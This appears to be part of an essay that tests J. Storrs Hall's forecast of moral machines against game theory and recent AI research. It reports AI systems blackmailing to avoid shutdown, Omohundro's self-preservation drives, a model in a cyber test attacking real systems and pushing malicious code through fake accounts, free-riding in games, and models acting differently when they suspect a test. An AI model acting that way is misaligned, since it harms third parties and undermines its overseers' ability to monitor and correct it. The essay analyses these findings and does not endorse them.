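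The survey shows that honest societies are richer, but not that each member gains by being honest. A clever thief may do best in a rich country where everybody else is honest. The crime figures have a similar weakness. McCluskey argued that the low intelligence of most criminals is reassuring only if their number is what matters, because one relatively smart criminal can do enormous harm. He gave Mao as an example. An AI able to do damage on that scale would be dangerous even if nearly all other AIs behaved well.

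Hall's remaining reasons concern what machines could leave out or do differently:

- Children start out selfish because evolution has to prepare them for the worst surroundings they might meet. An AI can start out nice and learn selfishness only if it needs to.
- AIs could probably pass on what they have learned directly, so a new one might remember the hard lessons of many predecessors.
- They would not need our instinct for rank, which Hall blamed for slavery and for the results of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which ordinary people were willing to hurt others because a scientist told them to.
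- They could do without anger, which makes poker players bet aggressively and lose.
- They could understand their own motives better. People deceive themselves because the easiest way to lie convincingly is to believe the lie.

These are machines that somebody could build, and Hall usually described them that way. A company or an army might choose to build different ones. His claim about slavery also needs care, because owners bought and sold slaves in markets, and Hall wanted markets to replace rank.

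Hall described an experiment at Newcastle University to show how shallow human honesty can be. Psychologists there alternated pictures of eyes and flowers above the price list of an honor-system coffee service, and collected nearly three times as much money in the weeks with eyes. Hall inferred that we have an honesty "module" that simple cues switch on and off. Results from one department's coffee service are weak evidence for a module, but little else in his argument depends on it.

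### What would survive an upgrade

A machine that starts out good might not stay good. At the start of the 2006 lecture, Hall illustrated this problem by describing a simplified mind with two parts. A world model predicts what each action would lead to, and a utility function scores the results. The machine can correct its world model by comparing predictions with events, but it can't test its utility function this way, because that function is its only standard of good and bad. Hall still wanted the machine's values to mature, as a child's do.

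Hall looked for invariants, properties that stay the same as their owner changes. He proposed a love of knowledge, an understanding of economics and game theory, the ability to prove oneself trustworthy, and self-interest. The end of the lecture adds a long planning horizon. For example, an early chess program looked only one move ahead, so it would take a pawn with its queen and then lose the queen. Hall expected a self-improving AI to keep these traits because they are useful. He thought that within 50 years AIs would be essentially the only really moral creatures, and people would be learning from them.

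But traits that help with almost any goal also help with bad ones. A patient swindler benefits from knowing game theory and having a reputation for honesty. Hall's invariants would keep a machine competent and perhaps reliable as a business partner, but they don't include caring about people.

In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, a talk at the same Summit where Hall spoke, Omohundro (2007) gave a reason why a machine's caring might last. He argued that a self-improving system will remove flaws that waste its resources, such as circular preferences. If you prefer San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, you could drive in circles forever. A system without such flaws acts as a rational economic agent and protects its utility function, because a changed version would do the wrong things by its present standards. So a machine that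 truly valued people would have a reason not to delete its conscience, a reason missing from Hall's Summit talk. But the same reasoning applies to every other goal, and it discourages the moral growth that Hall hoped for.

Omohundro argued that almost any goal would give a machine four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources, and creativity. Even a chess machine would resist being switched off, and it might want a spaceship, since most resources are in space. Hall reasoned similarly that any goal implies self-interest, because two agents with different goals would each rather control a resource than leave it to the other. He welcomed self-interest in the right setting, because a creature that cares what happens to it responds to reward and punishment, whereas one that doesn't is hard to restrain. Omohundro feared that the drives, left unchecked, could produce something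 like an "obsessive paranoid sociopath", and he wanted people to choose the machines' goals very carefully.

The two conclusions differ mainly because Hall had in mind a machine that others can punish. He conceded under the heading "The Bad News" that this condition might not hold. AIs could differ in ability far more than people do, and those with an early lead could gather resources faster, which might remove the pressure to return favors. He also expected corporate AIs to start out selfish and military ones to have equally disturbing motives.

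### Trading with someone much weaker

Hall's answer to unequal ability was comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. In his example, you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while your neighbor Joe can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets and Joe makes eight doohickeys, which you buy from him for 12 widgets. That leaves you with 52 widgets and eight doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make alone. Joe gets 12 widgets for eight hours' work, when making them himself would have taken 12 hours.

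The arithmetic is right, but 12 widgets a day may not be enough for Joe to live on. In the time it takes to make a doohickey, Joe could make one widget and you could make two, so the price must lie between one widget and two. Joe can never earn more than 16 widgets a day, even if you become a thousand times more productive at both tasks. If food and rent cost him 20, he will starve even though every trade benefits both of you. Cheap machine-made goods might bring his costs down, but the machines would also compete with him for land and energy.

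Your gain shrinks too. At the old price, Joe's full day of work now saves you 1.8 seconds instead of half an hour. If dealing with him takes more time than it saves, you won't bother.

The example also assumes that you can't take Joe's workshop. Omohundro suggested that a weak system could use "energy encryption" to stop a strong one from taking its resources. The weak system would scramble its stored energy so that only it could unscramble it, and would throw away the key if attacked. The strong system would then get more by trading. People can similarly withhold their labor, but they can't encrypt farmland. Laws could protect them instead. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to want something like constitutional property rights for their own safety, though those rights might not cover people.

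### Those who cannot retaliate

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cheating fails because the victim can punish the cheat later. If the victim can't, the cheat keeps the 2 extra points, and a machine that understands game theory perfectly will understand that too. So understanding cooperation gives a machine a reason to be fair to its equals and to anyone they will defend, but no reason to be fair to people who are powerless and friendless.

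Hall's best available reply is a rule he discussed in the 2000 essay: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge had attributed it to I. J. Good, though nobody could find it in Good's writings. Hall doubted that anyone could derive such a rule from pure logic, but an AI could still follow it out of self-interest. Any AI may expect its successors to surpass it, and if they will judge it by how it treated weaker creatures, it has a reason to treat us well.

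This works only while no machine is sure of being the last in line. A machine that was sure nothing would ever surpass it would have no superior to fear. The machine just below it could work this out and would expect no reward for good behavior. The same reasoning would apply to each machine further down, including those that deal with us. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can break down in the same way when both players know which round is the last, and Axelrod kept the length of the matches secret in his second tournament.

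In the essay, Hall defines a moral code as something that holds even when it conflicts with self-interest, so a machine with a real conscience would be fair to us without needing a self-interested reason. But its builders would have to give it that conscience, since it would not develop one just by becoming smarter.

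## Do the AI systems built since then bear out the moral forecast?

Hall was reasoning about machines that nobody had built yet. Today's commercial AI systems are mostly large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing and which their makers then train further in how to behave. Researchers can put a model through the same game or temptation hundreds of times and count how often it makes each choice.

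Most comparisons have been between models, whereas Hall's forecast compares machines with people. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by an Anthropic researcher, does compare a model with people. It calls most current models pretty well aligned, meaning roughly that they behave as their makers intend. The researcher thought that choosing between what Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, would want on full reflection and what a median human would want would be close to a toss-up. This is an insider's opinion and falls short of Hall's forecast, but it is much closer to that forecast than to the Singularity Institute's scenario of values warped beyond recognition.

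### Does conduct follow intelligence?

Hall thought that smarter creatures are more likely to see that cheating doesn't benefit them in the long run. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested a similar idea by comparing ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. In its version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player has 100 points and either keeps them or gives them to the other player, who receives double. Each model played 100 single games.

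| Company and models | Gifts without reasoning | Gifts with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 95 | 16 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 3 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on) | 100 | 96 |

This looks bad for Hall, but he agreed that a player gains by cheating in a single game with a stranger, so a repeated game is a fairer test. Li and Shirado put models in groups of four for ten rounds. In each round, a player either kept 100 points or put them into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and split evenly. The models didn't know how many rounds there would be, but after each one they learned the result and were told that the same group would play again.

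A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 of them back, so keeping them is always better within a round. Each player ends the round with 200 points if everyone contributes and 100 if nobody does. A lone free-rider ends with 250. Suppose the others would respond to free-riding by never contributing again, and let *w* be the chance of another round. Contributing is then worthwhile if 200/(1 − *w*) ≥ 250 + 100*w*/(1 − *w*), or *w* ≥ 1/3. A selfish player who expected the game to go on could therefore have had good reason to cooperate.

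The o1 models mostly didn't cooperate. Full cooperation would create 4,000 extra points for a group over ten rounds, and Li and Shirado seem to report earnings on that scale. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 on average, while all-o1 groups cooperated about 20 percent of the time and earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than the GPT-4o players by free-riding on their contributions, but the more o1 players a group had, the less it earned overall. In groups with two of each, cooperation fell from 57.5 percent to below 50 percent.

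These two models may differ in other ways, so Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason at length before a single round of the pool game. With fifteen steps of reasoning, its cooperation rate fell from 96 percent to 33 percent. Its reasoning apparently got as far as the advantage of free-riding but no further.

Hall could reply that a smarter model would get past this stage, and Li and Shirado allow that more careful reasoning might lead to cooperation. The models they used are several generations old. But Claude's behavior hardly changed when it reasoned, and DeepSeek's V3 kept its points without any explicit reasoning. How a company trains its model seems to matter at least as much as how long the model reasons.

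These games also don't recreate the conditions in which Hall expected machine morality to evolve. The AIs he describes live indefinitely, keep track of one another and lose partners if they cheat. The models in the experiment had learned their behavior from human text and human trainers, and cheating had no consequences for them after the game ended.

Evidence from outside the games is more troubling. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and the testers had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations.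 XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that in one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The safeguards that Anthropic puts around its generally released models were off, so the runs tested what the model had learned in training.

UK AISI's researchers then recreated the test in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. Hall expected good conduct to follow from understanding, but in these tests the model could say that an attack was harmful and still carry it out.

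More capable models do not always behave worse, either. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reported that the newer Mythos 5.2 strayed outside its test environment far less often than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum had already reported that Anthropic and UK AISI disagreed over whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. Neither explanation matches Hall's, which is that a smarter machine sees for itself why it should behave well.

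### The nearest thing to a conscience

Hall also thought that AIs could start out nice, with a conscience made of built-in moral machinery and a learned ethic. The nearest thing today to such a conscience is Anthropic's constitution, a document that states how its Claude models should behave and why. It corresponds to the learned ethic, but the built-in machinery has no clear counterpart because Anthropic trains a general-purpose network without a separate moral part.

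Hall hoped that machines would escape many of our faults because people would construct them "entirely of human ideas" and could choose the best ones. But human ideas include much science fiction about treacherous machines. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think these stories help explain a result from 2025, when models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 percent of runs, according to an Anthropic summary reproduced in skybrian's *Teaching Claude why*.

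Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of conversations. It hadn't covered the kind of work Claude did in the blackmail test, where it acted as an agent with tools and a task of its own. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had read about AIs. In a related test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

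Researchers tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it committed blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. They then averaged the rates across the three tests.

| Extra training | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | about 3% |
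| Conversations advising a person who faces an ethical dilemma | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

Training on conversations in which the AI only advised a person facing a dilemma worked best, although these looked least like the tests. It also used only about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of imitation tests. This is good evidence for Hall's preference for a conscience over a list of rules. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the blackmail test, which, like Hammurabi's code, covered only particular cases. The model almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

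In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution together with invented stories about admirable AIs. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, though the stories weren't about blackmail. Even Opus 4.5 still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, so it had apparently not taken on Claude's character completely.

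These percentages come from a staged temptation and are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something visceral to describe to policymakers (quoted in Willison, 2026). No Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test, but Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out dangerous situations that their tests miss.

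Other research suggests that a good start can be fragile. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Bad lessons can spread more widely, as in the models that Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, which misbehaved across many kinds of questions after further training on one narrow task. The misbehavior was uneven, and the researchers could partly predict where it would appear from the model's internal activity before that training. A later owner who retrains a well-behaved model might therefore spoil it without meaning to.

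Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through a later stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. This was a gentle test, because people ran that stage and chose exercises meant to make the model harmless. For Hall's forecast to hold, a good character must survive much more, since he expected machines to improve themselves beyond recognition. No study has yet followed a model's values through repeated redesigns that the model carried out itself.

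### Reading a machine's motives

Hall wanted AIs to be open source so that outsiders could inspect their motives. Some companies publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with enough hardware can run such a model, test it, retrain it and check that two copies are identical. But the weights include no written statement of the model's goals, and a language model has no separate goal-setting part of the kind Hall thought machines might publish.

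Anthropic had an investigator go through transcripts from its audit of Mythos 5.2 with tools for reading the model's internal states. A judge scored each transcript for how far any awareness of being tested had shaped what the model did. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that such awareness influenced a real choice in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

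UK AISI found that in 96 percent of the runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. This is higher than Anthropic's figure partly because a model can consider the possibility without acting on it. UK AISI wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended, and that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

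Hall had noticed the same weakness in people. The coffee drinkers at Newcastle paid more under a picture of eyes, and he quoted H. L. Mencken's definition of conscience as "the inner voice that warns us somebody may be looking". That definition also fits a model that behaves well because it detects a likely test. In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks anyone is watching.

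The suspicion can also make conduct worse. During the UK AISI incident and in the simulations that followed, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the test, and Järviniemi and colleagues found its justifications invalid. Hall expected AIs to understand their own motives better than people do, but the model's written reasoning looked very much like a rationalization, whether or not it was deceiving itself in any deeper sense. Anyone who relied on that reasoning to learn the model's motives would have misjudged them.

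Companies can at least inspect what their models have done. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. An evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation but had mistakenly connected it to the internet. The search missed some transcripts, and a fourth case was found in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, without finding another case as serious. Few human auditors could read that many transcripts, but this method relies on one Claude to inspect another.

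Hall modeled inspection on the financial audit. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would cause catastrophic harm by acting against the company's intentions. It rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted. Anthropic listed as one limitation that its models might recognize tests more often than it believed.

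METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the training, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. On this view, outsiders can trust the models for now largely because the models couldn't do much harm, and that reason will weaken as the models become more capable.

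The terms of the review were also much weaker than those of a compulsory audit. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, though it removed nothing. METR expected different terms for future reviews.

### Machines without a conscience

Hall predicted that somebody would almost certainly build a superhuman AI with no conscience, probably by about 2027. He expected the danger to come from companies and armies, because they sponsored much of the most advanced research. A company would want its AI to make money, and an army would not tolerate a machine that questioned orders on moral grounds.

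At least one leading company has done better than Hall expected. In 2007 he wrote that most AI research made no reference to moral structures, and that there would be time to worry about the brakes once the engine was working. Anthropic now publishes a constitution and trains the Claude models it offers to the general public on it. Commercial pressure may also help, since few customers want an assistant that blackmails their staff, and Hall observed that AIs could multiply simply by being useful enough for people to buy more of them.

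But safety work still came after capability. Anthropic overhauled its safety training only after Claude 4 had misbehaved. Kutasov and colleagues warn that capability training is growing so quickly and becoming so varied that companies can't assume their standard safety data will keep up.

The forecast about armies is harder to judge. In the 2026 war on Iran, the US military used Maven, a Palantir targeting system that reportedly ran Claude. But Anthropic's constitution covers only its mainline, general-access models, and the company makes special models for national security customers, so it may not have trained the version in Maven on the same constitution. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei said a human makes the final decision. Even a model with a conscience may make little difference in such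 a system if it sees only intelligence to sort and nothing it would recognize as a moral choice.

One company's constitution can't refute Hall's forecast, because the forecast requires only one builder to leave the conscience out. Leaving it out looks easy. Kutasov and colleagues found that a short instruction telling a model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals made it misbehave more often, and anyone who has a model's published weights can retrain it as they like. It is harder to make the machine superhuman in every area.
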